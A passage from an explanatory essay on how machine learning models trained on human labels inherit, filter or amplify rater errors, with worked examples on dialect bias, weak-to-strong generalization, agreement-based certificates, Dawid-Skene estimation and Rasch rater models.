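Subtracting the rate for dialect A from the rate for dialect B gives a gap of (m_B − m_A)(1 − 2s). With m_B at 25%, m_A at zero and s at 10%, the gap is 25 × 0.8 = 20 points, compared with 25 points without slips. If raters slipped on 20% of labels, their accuracy would be 74% and their gap 15 points, while the imitator's would stay at 90% and 25 points. More slips therefore make the imitator look better on accuracy, but worse on the gap, when it is compared with the raters.

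Whether the imitator is less biased than the average rater depends on the kind of bias. It is less harsh overall because, when 20% of comments are offensive, it flags 30% and the average rater flags 34%. False flags fall from 120 to 100 for people who write in dialect B and from 40 to none for those who write in dialect A, so dialect A writers benefit more.

Removing raters' slips widens the gap between dialects only when labels have fixed categories, because any slip then moves an answer to the other category. If raters gave numerical scores and their slips averaged out to zero, removing the slips would leave the average gap unchanged.

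### Errors that the model can't represent

A model can also avoid learning an error that raters make consistently, if the model has no way to reproduce that error. Much of the research on this effect began with *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a weak model to stand in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, on correct labels for a task, had it label new examples, and then trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels. GPT-4 did better at the task than GPT-2, but not as well as when it was trained on correct labels.

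Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a formula for the improvement. They call the mean squared difference between the trained model's outputs and the labels it learned from the misfit. Under certain conditions,

model's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit,

where both errors are mean squared errors against the correct answers. Whatever the model fails to copy is then error that it has avoided.

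In a hypothetical example, each essay has a quality q and a handwriting score h, which are independent and each either +1 or −1. The correct mark, measured from the class average, is 3q. The model reads typed copies, so it can learn any multiple of q but nothing that depends on h.

| Rater | Labels | Rater's error | Misfit | Model learns | Model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards neat handwriting | 3q + 2h | 4 | 4 | 3q | 0 |
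| Exaggerates differences in quality | 5q | 4 | 0 | 5q | 4 |
| Does some of both | 4q + 2h | 5 | 4 | 4q | 1 |

The rater who rewards handwriting and the rater who exaggerates quality are equally inaccurate, but the model inherits none of the first rater's error and all of the second's. In every row, the rater's error equals the misfit plus the model's error, by Pythagoras' theorem. If q and h are perpendicular axes, the labels are a point on the graph and the model can only reach points on the q axis. Training finds the nearest of these, which is directly below the labels. The correct answer is also on the q axis, so the labels, the trained model and the correct answer form a right-angled triangle.

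The proof by Charikar and colleagues applies to any convex set of functions, meaning one where any blend of two functions in the set is also in the set. The angle at the model's position must then be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, the model could get closer to the labels by moving slightly towards the correct answer, but it is already as close as it can get. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the sum of the other two terms. The proof also assumes squared error, enough data to find the best fit and, most importantly, that the model can represent the correct answer.

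Training only the last layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition. Charikar and colleagues did this for 100 artificial tasks and for three datasets on properties of molecules, such as solubility. In both cases the improvement was close to the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training classifiers. It also gives a similar result for sets that are not convex, using mixtures of several strong models, with an extra error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

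Careless slips resemble the handwriting error, because nothing in a comment predicts them. A large enough network could still memorise the slips in its training data, so developers may have to limit how closely it fits the labels, for instance by stopping training early. The misreadings in dialect B are more like the exaggeration of quality, because they depend on the words in a comment, which a language model can easily represent. If raters had reacted to commenters' profile pictures, a model that saw just the text could copy the reaction only indirectly, if people with certain pictures tended to write in a certain way.

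### Errors that follow an easily learned feature

A model that can represent the correct answer can still learn a different rule if the labels support that rule and it is just as easy to learn. The rule may rely on a spurious correlation, which is a link between a feature and the correct label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label correct. In one standard dataset, for example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. A classifier can do well on most pictures by relying on the background, but it will fail on waterbirds photographed on land.

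Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied what a strong student learns from a weak teacher in such cases. Let ℓ be the share of minority cases (such as waterbirds on land) among the correctly labelled examples that the teacher learns from. Let u be their share among the examples that the teacher then labels for the student, and t their share in the test. In a simplified mathematical model, and up to a common factor, the errors are

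- p + (t − ℓ)²D for the teacher
- 1 + (u − ℓ)²D for the student.

D measures how different the two groups are. p is at least 2, and is larger if the teacher uses more features to distinguish the groups. The student's formula is for a favourable case, in which the student has unlimited examples from the teacher and encodes the groups in an entirely different way.

If u equals ℓ, the student is always better. But suppose minority cases make up 40% of the teacher's examples, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The teacher's error is then p + 0.01D and the student's is 1 + 0.09D, so the student is worse when D exceeds 12.5(p − 1). More labels from the same teacher would not help, since the formula already assumes an unlimited number.

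The theory shows that an unbalanced sample can cancel the student's advantage, but it does not cover a fixed prejudice. The teacher's errors in this mathematical model come from learning on a small and noisy sample, so enough correct labels would eliminate them. Labelling more comments would not correct raters who misread a dialect.

Liu and colleagues also tested pairs of image models, a teacher and a student, on four datasets in which either the background correlated with the type of bird, animal or object, or age correlated with gender. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, the student's advantage over the teacher grew as the student's examples became more balanced. When the teacher had learned from unbalanced data, the student did better than the teacher if the student's examples were equally unbalanced, but this advantage shrank as those examples became more balanced. This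 surprised the researchers because balancing the data is a common remedy for spurious correlations. It suggests that collecting more comments in dialect B would not necessarily help a model if the same raters labelled them.

Retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, using a measure of error less sensitive to wrong labels, improved its average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird dataset, accuracy for the worst-performing group rose by 21% in relative terms. This method doesn't require anyone to identify the minority cases, but the researchers needed correct labels to confirm that it worked.

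Models can also amplify a bias. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people saw arrays of 12 faces and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Their answers were slightly biased, and a neural network trained on those answers was more biased in the same direction.

A model that always picks the most common answer can exaggerate a slight bias in its raters. Suppose half of the arrays are sadder on average, but raters can't tell which ones and answer "sad" 55% of the time, which is 5 percentage points too often. A model that can't tell either, and always picks the likelier answer, will label every array "sad", which is 50 points too often. Both the raters and the model are right half the time. The chess networks also preferred the most common answer, but they benefited because the most common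 move was often a good one.

In the next stage of the experiment, new participants gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. Their bias increased, which did not happen when people interacted only with other people. This matters for testing as well as training, because raters who see a model's suggestions before they provide reference labels could come to agree more with the model while both move away from the correct answers.

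### From a general expectation to a particular model

A model will probably not reproduce raters' careless slips, habits that differ from rater to rater, or reactions to things that its input does not contain or reveal. It is likely to keep errors that most raters share and that can be predicted from the input, and it may make them more consistently than any rater did. A preference for longer answers is one such error, because a reward model can easily detect length.

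To apply this to a particular model, the developer would have to know which errors the raters make, and the labels don't show that. Nor does the misfit, although anyone can measure it. In the essay example, suppose handwriting really should count, so that the correct mark is 3q + 2h, and a rater gives exactly that mark. The model still learns 3q and the misfit is still 4, but now the rater has no error and the model has an error of 4. Li and Cai give the exact relationship for a model that finds the best fit within a linear set of functions:

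improvement = filtered error − missed target.

The filtered error is the mean square of the part of the rater's error that the model can't represent, and the missed target is the mean square of the part of the correct answer that it can't represent. Both add to the misfit between the model and the rater, but the filtered error makes the model more accurate, while the missed target makes it less accurate.

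Charikar and colleagues observed this reversal when they swapped their models' roles, so that the one with better internal features supervised the one with worse features. The misfit then matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened when they kept the larger network as the student but gave both networks little data for learning their features. The larger network had learned worse features than the smaller one, so its size did not indicate whether its disagreements with the smaller network were improvements.

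Charikar and colleagues also propose choosing among several trained students by picking the one with the smallest value of its supervisor's error minus the misfit. On one of the molecule datasets, this picked the best of eight students. Calculating the supervisor's error requires correct answers, though. If all the conditions of the proof held, a student's error could be no higher than this value, but the actual errors were 0.04 to 0.17 higher.

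A more recent method removes bad labels before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict from a teacher model's internal activity whether each of its labels was correct, and kept only the labels that seemed most reliable. In one comparison on multiple-choice questions, the teacher was right 43.1% of the time and the student 73.8% before training. Training on randomly selected labels from the teacher raised the student to 74.7%, on filtered labels to 80.9%, and on correct labels to 81.2%. Keeping only labels on which two teachers agreed gave 76.7%, as one would expect if the teachers shared some errors. The filter had learned from separate questions with known answers. It worked on other question sets of the same type but was less reliable on other types of task, so using it on offensive comments would probably require some comments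 whose correct labels are already known.

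## Can agreement statistics certify that a model beats its raters?

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu make two assumptions about how errors are related and derive a certificate that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. They use the labels to calculate an upper bound on the average rater's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the average rater's upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average rater.

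### The two bounds

Two raters who are both right about an item must give it the same label, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be their accuracies. The first assumption is that a rater is at least as likely to be right about the items another rater gets right as about items in general. This is plausible, because easy items tend to be easy for everyone. It follows that

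agreement between i and j ≥ share of items both get right ≥ pᵢ × pⱼ.

Averaging over all pairs, including each rater paired with themselves, turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy. Therefore

average rater accuracy ≤ √(mean pairwise agreement).

If raters agree on 81% of items, for example, their average accuracy is at most 90%.

Raters always agree with themselves, so including self-pairs makes the bound too high when the panel is small. Xu and colleagues also calculate a tighter bound without self-pairs, but it can fail if raters differ in skill. For example, if one rater is always right and another is right half the time, they agree on half of all yes-or-no items. The tighter bound is then the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71, which is below their actual average accuracy of 0.75.

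The minimum for the model's accuracy comes from comparing the model with the majority vote or another combined label. The model's accuracy and its agreement with the vote both include the items that both get right. Agreement also includes the items on which the model repeats the vote's mistake, while accuracy also includes those on which the model is right and the vote is wrong. The second assumption is that when the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the mistake. Its accuracy is then at least as high as its agreement with the vote.

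For yes-or-no labels, this assumption means the model must be right about at least half of the items the vote gets wrong. Xu and colleagues call it mild because even random guessing would satisfy it. But a model trained on the raters' labels may have learned their mistakes, and so could do worse than guessing on these items.

Both bounds are estimated from a limited number of items. With N items, the chance that an agreement rate is off by more than t in a given direction is at most e^(−2Nt²). Xu and colleagues split the margin between the two bounds into an error allowance for each, then subtract the chances of exceeding those allowances from 1 to get a confidence score.

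### Tests with known answers and older benchmarks

To check the assumptions, Xu and colleagues generated 100 images for each of two tasks and had ten crowd workers label them. Each image contained 20 to 40 objects, and the workers had to say which of three colours or which of five shapes was the most common. On average, a worker was right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. On images that another worker got right, these figures rose to 85.0% and 58.6%, so the first assumption held.

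They also trained a strong and a weak image model for each task. When the workers' majority vote on colour was wrong, both models were always right. On shape, the strong model was right in 89.5% of such cases and the weak one in 57.9%. The second assumption held too, although the shape figures probably come from only 19 images (17 and 11 correct). The strong models received certificates with more than four workers for colour and more than six for shape.

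However, these models learned from computer-generated images with known contents, not from the workers' labels, so they couldn't have picked up the workers' mistakes from those labels. The experiment therefore doesn't test the second assumption where it is most doubtful.

Xu and colleagues then applied the method to language benchmarks without known answers. The task in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) is to judge how positive a text is, and the task in the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) is to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

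| Benchmark | Test items | Bound on average rater | Tighter bound | Best model's agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 2,210 | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% | No certificate |
| SST, two classes | 1,821 | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| SNLI | 10,000 | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |

The confidence scores use the tighter bound. With the more cautious bound of 90.4%, the same formula gives about 71% for SNLI. The tighter bound is probably fair here, because the labels came from a large pool of workers and the places on the panel weren't assigned to particular people. The second assumption is a bigger concern, because developers train models for SNLI on labels from the same kind of workers who label the test. The models in the comparison date from 2015 to 2020 and are far behind current ones, but a newer model trained on the raters' labels would raise the same concern.

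### The certificate in the dialect example

Two raters in the dialect example agree when neither slips or both do, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. This gives an upper bound of √0.82, or 90.6%, on their average accuracy, well above their actual accuracy of 82%. The bound could hardly be tighter, because the raters would produce the same labels if the 100 disputed comments really were offensive, and they would then be 90% accurate.

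The table adds a harsher imitator, which copies the majority vote but also flags 90 more inoffensive comments in dialect B.

| | Agreement with majority vote | Certificate | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rater | 90% | – | 82% | 20 points |
| Imitator | 100% | Yes | 90% | 25 points |
| Harsher imitator | 91% | Yes | 81% | 47.5 points |
| Accurate model | 90% | No | 100% | 0 points |

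From 1,000 comments, the method certifies with about 99.9% confidence that the imitator is more accurate than the average rater. This is true, but the method also implies that the imitator is always right, when its true accuracy is 90%. The second assumption fails because the imitator repeats every mistake the vote makes. The certificate covers only accuracy, so it can't show that the imitator's gap between dialects is wider than the raters'.

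The harsher imitator's certificate is false, because this model is less accurate than the average rater. The margin is small, so certifying the model with 95% confidence would take over 200,000 comments, and more data would only increase confidence in the wrong answer.

The accurate model satisfies both assumptions but gets no certificate, because it can't agree with the vote more often than the vote is right. With these raters, a perfect model gets one only if the vote is wrong about fewer than 9.4% of comments, slightly below the 10% rate of careless slips. If raters slipped on 20% of labels, the limit would rise to 17.5%. An unbiased model can therefore get a certificate most easily when the raters are careless and share few biases.

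Testing each dialect separately doesn't help. Raters agree with each other 82% of the time in both dialects, although they are 90% accurate in dialect A and 74% accurate in dialect B. The accurate model would pass in dialect A with 100% agreement and fail in dialect B with 80%, so an evaluator could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model has trouble with dialect B.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small number of correct answers, where possible, to check the assumptions. A random sample of 100 comments would contain about ten that the majority labels incorrectly. If a model had at least an even chance of labelling each of these correctly, independently of the others, the chance of it repeating all ten mistakes would be less than one in a thousand. A small sample could therefore identify a model that only imitates the majority, provided that whoever supplies the correct answers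 knows dialect B.

### Is agreement between raters a ceiling?

The certificate conflicts with a common belief that a model can't perform better than raters agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this belief in research papers, university lectures and slides by textbook authors. It can lead a team to stop using an expensive dataset once a model reaches the supposed limit. They cite an earlier review by Boguslav and Cohen, which found no evidence for the limit and identified 20 systems that had exceeded it.

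Richie and colleagues simulated two raters who each say yes with a probability that rises with a number x. A model trained on 1,000 of their labels always gave the more likely answer for each x. On new items, the model's agreement with the raters was 0.67 on the F1 scale (which combines precision and recall), while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.58.

They then varied how consistent the raters were, how much their thresholds differed, how much they relied on a second feature that the model couldn't see, and whether the model answered partly at random. In 46 of 54 combinations, the model agreed with the raters more than they agreed with each other. The exceptions were mainly cases where the model was missing important information or answered at random. A difference between the raters' thresholds helped the model, because it learned a compromise threshold that was closer to each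 rater's than theirs were to each other.

Real annotators can show the same pattern. Six people categorised documents for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of web text, and each agreed more with two language models than with the other people.

Agreement between raters therefore limits neither a model's accuracy nor its agreement with raters. A model agrees with raters most when it always gives their most common answer to each item. Similarly, Calderon and colleagues prove that the model with the best possible score on their alternative annotator test is the one that predicts the majority vote. In the dialect example, the imitator exceeds the supposed ceiling, while the accurate model only reaches it. Exceeding the ceiling is thus a sign of consistency, and a model can be consistent while sharing all the raters' biases. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures,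 argues that human labels can no longer be an unquestioned standard, but also warns that models may reproduce systematic biases even when they are more consistent than people.

Where raters share few errors, agreement can still be a good guide. Omar and colleagues checked their newer version of the alternative annotator test on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with known labels that people had identified with 94% accuracy on average. They tried 45 combinations of model and prompting method. Eight of the nine that were at least as accurate as the people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. When they simulated a bias shared by people and model, the test still passed fewer than 5% of the worse models. But "worse" here means noisier, so this doesn't show that the test would reject a model for being as biased as its raters. Omar and colleagues describe shared bias as a limitation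 of every test that relies on human labels.

Rankings become less accurate when judges share errors with the models they assess. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to mark other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It gave less credit to models more accurate than itself, because it couldn't reward a right answer to a question it had got wrong.

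### Estimating error rates without known answers

A more ambitious approach treats the target as a hidden variable and estimates it together with every judge's error rates. Dawid and Skene developed this method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for medical records, where several observers may report the same fact about a patient differently. It is now a standard way to combine labels from people or language models, and works as follows.

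1. Guess the correct label for each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and calculate how common each label is and how often each judge makes each kind of mistake.
3. Use these rates to calculate the probability of each possible label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Suppose 20% of comments are offensive and three raters each make mistakes 10% of the time. Two flag a comment and the third doesn't. The weight in favour of "offensive" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0162, and the weight against is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0072. The probability that the comment is offensive is 0.0162 / (0.0162 + 0.0072), or 69%. If the third rater made mistakes only 1% of the time, the probability would be 17%, so one reliable rater can outweigh two less reliable ones.

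Step 3 multiplies the judges' error rates together, which is valid only if their errors are independent given the target. *Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* explains this condition for tests for infection in animals. Once we know whether an animal is infected, knowing the result of one test should not help us predict the result of the other.

With this assumption, we can tell whether the labels contain enough information to estimate the judges' error rates by comparing the number of independent frequencies with the number of unknowns. R judges who answer yes or no can produce 2^R patterns, whose frequencies add up to 1, so each population of items supplies 2^R − 1 independent frequencies. The unknowns are two error rates per judge and the true share of positive items in each population. Two judges and one population give three frequencies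 for five unknowns. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) solves this by adding a second population with a different share of positive items but the same error rates, which gives six frequencies for six unknowns. With three judges, one population is enough, because it gives seven frequencies for seven unknowns.

*Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applies Hui and Walter's method to machine learning classifiers. If an evaluator applied it to two raters, with the two dialects as the populations, it couldn't detect that the raters are harsher in dialect B, because it assumes that each rater's error rates are the same in both populations. It would fit the labels perfectly with 10% error rates in both dialects, and estimate that 20% of comments in dialect A and 40% in dialect B are offensive. In fact, 20% are offensive in both dialects,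 and the raters' false positive rate is three times as high in dialect B as in dialect A.

Dawid and Skene's method also fails when the errors are shared. Suppose an evaluator applies it to all 1,000 comments, using one rater's labels and the outputs of the imitator and the accurate model.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 82% | 90% |
| Imitator | 90% | 100% |
| Accurate model | 100% | 90% |

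The method looks for a hidden label that makes the judges' errors independent. The rater and the imitator both misread the same 100 comments, so the judges' errors are not independent when measured against the target. They are independent when measured against the majority vote, because the rater differs from it only by random slips. The method therefore treats the majority vote as the truth and counts the accurate model's 100 corrections as mistakes. A goodness-of-fit check would not reveal this error, and adding more raters with the same bias would not change the estimates.

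Even if errors were independent, the calculation couldn't show which hidden label means "offensive". Swapping the two labels and adjusting every error rate to match would fit the data equally well. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which applies the method to language models used as judges, chooses the version that agrees better with majority votes. This is reasonable if most judges are usually right, but that is another assumption the labels can't confirm.

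Judges' errors can also be strongly correlated when the judges did not obviously learn from one another's labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language models' answers with reference labels and found an average correlation of 0.391 between two models' errors. By a standard formula, nine judges with that correlation are as informative as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of these unanimous mistakes came from a shared bias towards answering "contradiction" too often.

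Medical and veterinary researchers often have to compare tests whose errors may be correlated. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* used two antibody tests that measure the same biological process, so it included terms that let their errors be correlated. A model trained on its raters' labels calls for at least as much caution. But each extra term adds an unknown, and three judges in one population provide no extra information with which to estimate it. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends deciding in advance which tests depend on each other, based on how they work. But an evaluator may know that a model learned from its raters without knowing which of their errors it copied.

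### Biases shared by groups of raters

Some raters' errors vary with their backgrounds, and a refinement called GroupAnno estimates these patterns. In *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Thekinen and colleagues (2022) studied Wikipedia comments that crowd workers had labelled as toxic or not. Among comments labelled by both native and non-native English speakers, native speakers flagged 16.9% as toxic and non-native speakers flagged 11.8%. Raters over 30 also flagged more than younger raters.

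GroupAnno gives every rater a sensitivity and a specificity, and builds each of them as a sum:

rater's rate = overall average + effects of the rater's groups + individual effect.

It helps most with raters who have labelled only a few items, because the habits of their groups provide a first estimate of each rater's own habits. The method learns these effects while it infers the correct labels and trains a classifier. In simulations with known answers, it estimated group effects fairly accurately and inferred the correct label 92% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for majority voting.

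GroupAnno's results on real comments are harder to interpret. The Wikipedia data had no correct answers, so Liu, Thekinen and colleagues tested classifiers only on comments where more than 80% of raters agreed, and treated the majority label as true. GroupAnno scored 0.962 for toxicity, compared with 0.951 for majority voting. In the dialect example, about 90% of raters flag each misread comment, so most of these comments would enter such a test set with the wrong label. A second dataset had a better standard for comparison, because annotators discussed 762 texts until they agreed on the labels. GroupAnno inferred 82.5% of those labels correctly, compared with 78.6% for majority voting. Discussion can correct slips and individual misunderstandings, but it may not correct a misunderstanding that everyone shares.

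GroupAnno can show that one group of raters is harsher than another. To estimate which group is closer to the target, it assumes that errors are independent and starts from the majority vote. It also gives each rater the same error rates for all comments, so it can't represent someone who judges dialect A well but misreads dialect B. Suppose 30% of the raters in the example knew dialect B and made only careless slips. The method's estimated labels would probably still follow the other 70%, and it would then estimate that the better-informed raters catch only 63% of offensive comments, when they actually catch 90%.

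## What can psychometric models of raters show?

Exam boards have dealt with disagreement between raters for much longer than AI developers. A student should not fail because their essay went to a harsh marker. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and other traits, therefore try to separate the quality of a piece of work from the habits of whoever scored it. Like Dawid and Skene's method, their models treat quality as a hidden variable, but usually place it on a continuous scale. Researchers now also apply these models to AI systems that mark essays or judge the answers of other AI systems.

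### Separating quality from severity

One of the most widely used is the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. In the form that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives, it is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − λ − τₖ.

Here Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives a performance the score k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the next lower score. θ is the person's ability, δ is the difficulty of the task, λ is the rater's severity, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step from score k − 1 to score k. The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds.

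Suppose raters either pass or fail an essay, the student's ability is 1, and the task and the step both have a difficulty of 0. A rater with a severity of −0.5 passes the essay with log-odds of 1.5, a probability of 82%, while a rater with a severity of +0.5 passes it with log-odds of 0.5, a probability of 62%. If both raters mark enough of the same essays, an exam board can estimate the one-logit difference between them from their pass rates and adjust the results of students whom only one of them marked.

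An evaluator can add a machine to the analysis as another rater and estimate its severity in the same way. Some measures of agreement, such as correlation, miss severity completely because uniform harshness doesn't affect them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 points below them.

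Human raters differ much less than the models do, at least when the raters have been trained. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays that two trained raters had each marked. The two raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages were spread over 15% to 33% of it.

The meaning of "severe" depends on the scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the Rasch model to hate speech, where a severe rater is one who needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful, and so is lenient towards the person who wrote it.

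### When every rater is equally harsh

Adding the same number to every person's ability and every rater's severity changes neither θ − λ nor any predicted score. Analysts therefore have to choose a zero point, such as by setting the average severity to zero. With that choice, if all three raters are one logit too harsh, each gets an estimated severity of 0, and every student's estimated ability is one logit too low.

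Adding a machine to the panel does not help identify which raters are biased. In the table, the human raters are too harsh in one world and the machine is too lenient in the other, but both worlds produce the same scores and the same estimates.

| | Severity if the people are too harsh | Severity if the machine is too lenient | Estimate in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three human raters | +1 | 0 | +0.25 |
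| Machine | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

Sunkavalli set the human scores as the zero point and checked that this choice did not affect the order of the models or the 219-point spread between them. The choice affects only claims that a model is harsher than people. On the English essays, all 11 models tested were harsher than the trained raters, but the models may be too harsh or the raters too generous.

The usual correction for a harsh model has the same limitation. Sunkavalli estimated each model's average difference from the human scores on 100 essays and subtracted it from the model's other scores. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all essays passed on the human scores but failed on the scores of one of the harshest models. After the correction, this share fell to 10%, but the share that the model passed and the human scores failed rose from 1% to 16%. If the human markers were too generous, the correction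 makes the model too generous as well.

Like the Rasch model, a simpler calculation cannot detect a bias that all raters share. *Speech MOS Multi-Task Learning and Rater Bias Correction* (Akrami and Gamper, 2022) estimates each rater's bias in judging sound quality as the average difference between that rater's scores and the mean of the other raters' scores for the same recordings. Correcting for this bias brought most raters' scores closer to those of a separate group of raters. But if every rater scores each recording one point too low, all these differences are zero.

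*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits people's and machines' ratings of summaries separately, which leaves even less to compare. Each fit has its own zero point for severity, so a person and a language model with the same estimate are equally strict relative to their own groups, but one may still be much stricter than the other. Exam boards can set a common zero by including essays that experts have scored, so that severity is measured relative to the experts.

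### When every rater is harsher on one group

Many Rasch-type models assume that a rater is equally severe towards everyone. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that this may be unrealistic. An analyst can replace the rater's severity, λ, with λ + γ, where γ is the rater's additional severity towards a particular group. This detects raters who treat a group differently than their colleagues do.

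Suppose one of three raters is 0.6 logits more severe towards group B than towards group A, and the other two treat the groups alike. The average difference in severity is 0.2 logits. If the analysis sets this average to zero, the three estimates become +0.4, −0.2 and −0.2. These estimates correctly show which rater differs from the others, but they make the two fair raters appear to favour group B.

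If all three raters are 0.6 logits more severe towards group B, every rater's estimated bias is zero, and the analysis underestimates group B's ability by 0.6 logits. If the evaluator then adds a machine that treats both groups alike, the average falls to 0.45 and the estimates become +0.15 for each person and −0.45 for the machine, making the only unbiased rater appear the most biased.

### How much of the variation comes from raters?

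Generalizability theory divides the variance of a set of scores into parts that come from the essays, the raters, the occasion and their combinations. It then predicts how reliable a score would be with more raters or repetitions. Sunkavalli had each model score every Portuguese essay three times and divided the variance in this way.

| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Essays answering the same question | 13,716 | 56.7% |
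| Models' general severity | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Models' reactions to particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repeated scoring by the same model | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Exam questions | 836 | 3.5% |
| Models' reactions to particular questions | 245 | 1.0% |

For a single score from a randomly chosen model, the four variance components that involve models or repetition add up to 9,641, which is a standard deviation of 98 points. Averaging three scores of the essay from the same model lowers the standard deviation only to 92 points, because only the repetition component shrinks, to a third of its size. Averaging one score from each of 12 models would lower it to 28 points, because all four components would shrink.

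These 28 points measure how far the average would move with a different panel of similar models. They don't include any bias that all such models share. If every model marks every essay down by 50 points, the variance doesn't change. If every model gives longer essays higher marks than they deserve, the extra marks count as differences between essays, which the theory treats as real differences in quality. The same would be true of a panel of people. A strong shared bias of this kind would also produce the large variance between essays and small variance between raters that an exam board hopes to see.

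### Matching people on a biased score

If two groups get different average scores on a task, the task may be unfair or the groups may differ in ability. Researchers therefore check for differential item functioning, where people of equal ability from different groups perform differently on the same task. They can't observe ability, so they often match people by their total test score.

Suppose a test has five essays, and raters take 2 marks off group B's first essay but score the others correctly. A student in group B whose essays all deserve 6 marks gets a total of 28 instead of 30. The matched student in group A also has 28 marks, or 5.6 per essay if the essays are equally good.

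- On the first essay, the student in group B gets 4 marks and the student in group A gets 5.6, so the essay seems to penalise group B by 1.6 marks.
- On each of the other essays, the marks are 6 and 5.6, so these seem to favour group B by 0.4.

The differences add up to zero because the students have the same total. To reduce this distortion, researchers can use purification, which means removing the suspicious essay from the total and matching people again. In this example, students matched on the other four essays both deserve 6 marks, so the full penalty of 2 marks on the first essay becomes visible.

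Purification works only if most tasks are fair. Suppose raters take 2 marks off four of the five essays by a student in group B, who gets 4 on each of those and 6 on the fifth. The total is 22, so the matched student in group A averages 4.4 per essay. The four biased essays then seem to penalise group B by only 0.4 marks each, while the fair essay seems to favour it by 1.6. Removing the fair essay and matching students on the other four makes those four look fair. If raters take 2 marks off all five essays, the comparison shows no bias even before any essay is removed.

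Researchers can look for differential rater functioning in the same way, by matching the people being rated on their average score from all raters and comparing the scores one rater gave each group. If most of the raters share a bias, this method makes the raters who don't share it look biased.

Matching essays on the rater's score also misleads when the score is noisy but unbiased. Suppose essays from group A deserve 6 marks on average and those from group B deserve 4, and that 80% of the variance in the rater's scores within each group reflects real differences in quality. Among essays the rater gave 5, those from group A then deserve 5.2 on average and those from group B deserve 4.8, because a score above its group's average is more likely to be too high than too low, and the reverse holds below the average. A machine that gave every essay the mark it deserved would therefore seem to penalise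 group B by 0.4 marks relative to group A.

Sunkavalli faced a similar problem when comparing weak and strong essays. On the Portuguese essays, the models' scores averaged 62 points above the human scores for the lowest-scoring fifth and 216 points below for the highest-scoring fifth. Noise in the human scores would produce some of this pattern. For the English essays, Sunkavalli therefore grouped the essays by one trained rater's scores and compared the models with the other's. The pattern persisted in two of the four sets, was absent in another and reversed in the last. Using a second rater solves this problem because the two raters' random errors are unrelated, but it would not reveal a bias they share.

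### Scoring a machine against an estimated true score

A machine's agreement with human scores is lower when those scores are noisy, even if the machine is equally good. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, corrects for this. Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, define it as

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) / (variance of T),

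where M is the machine's score and T is the essay's "true score". It is 1 for a machine that always gives the true score and 0 for one that does no better than giving every essay the average. Nobody can observe T, but if two people have scored each essay, an evaluator can estimate the PRMSE as follows.

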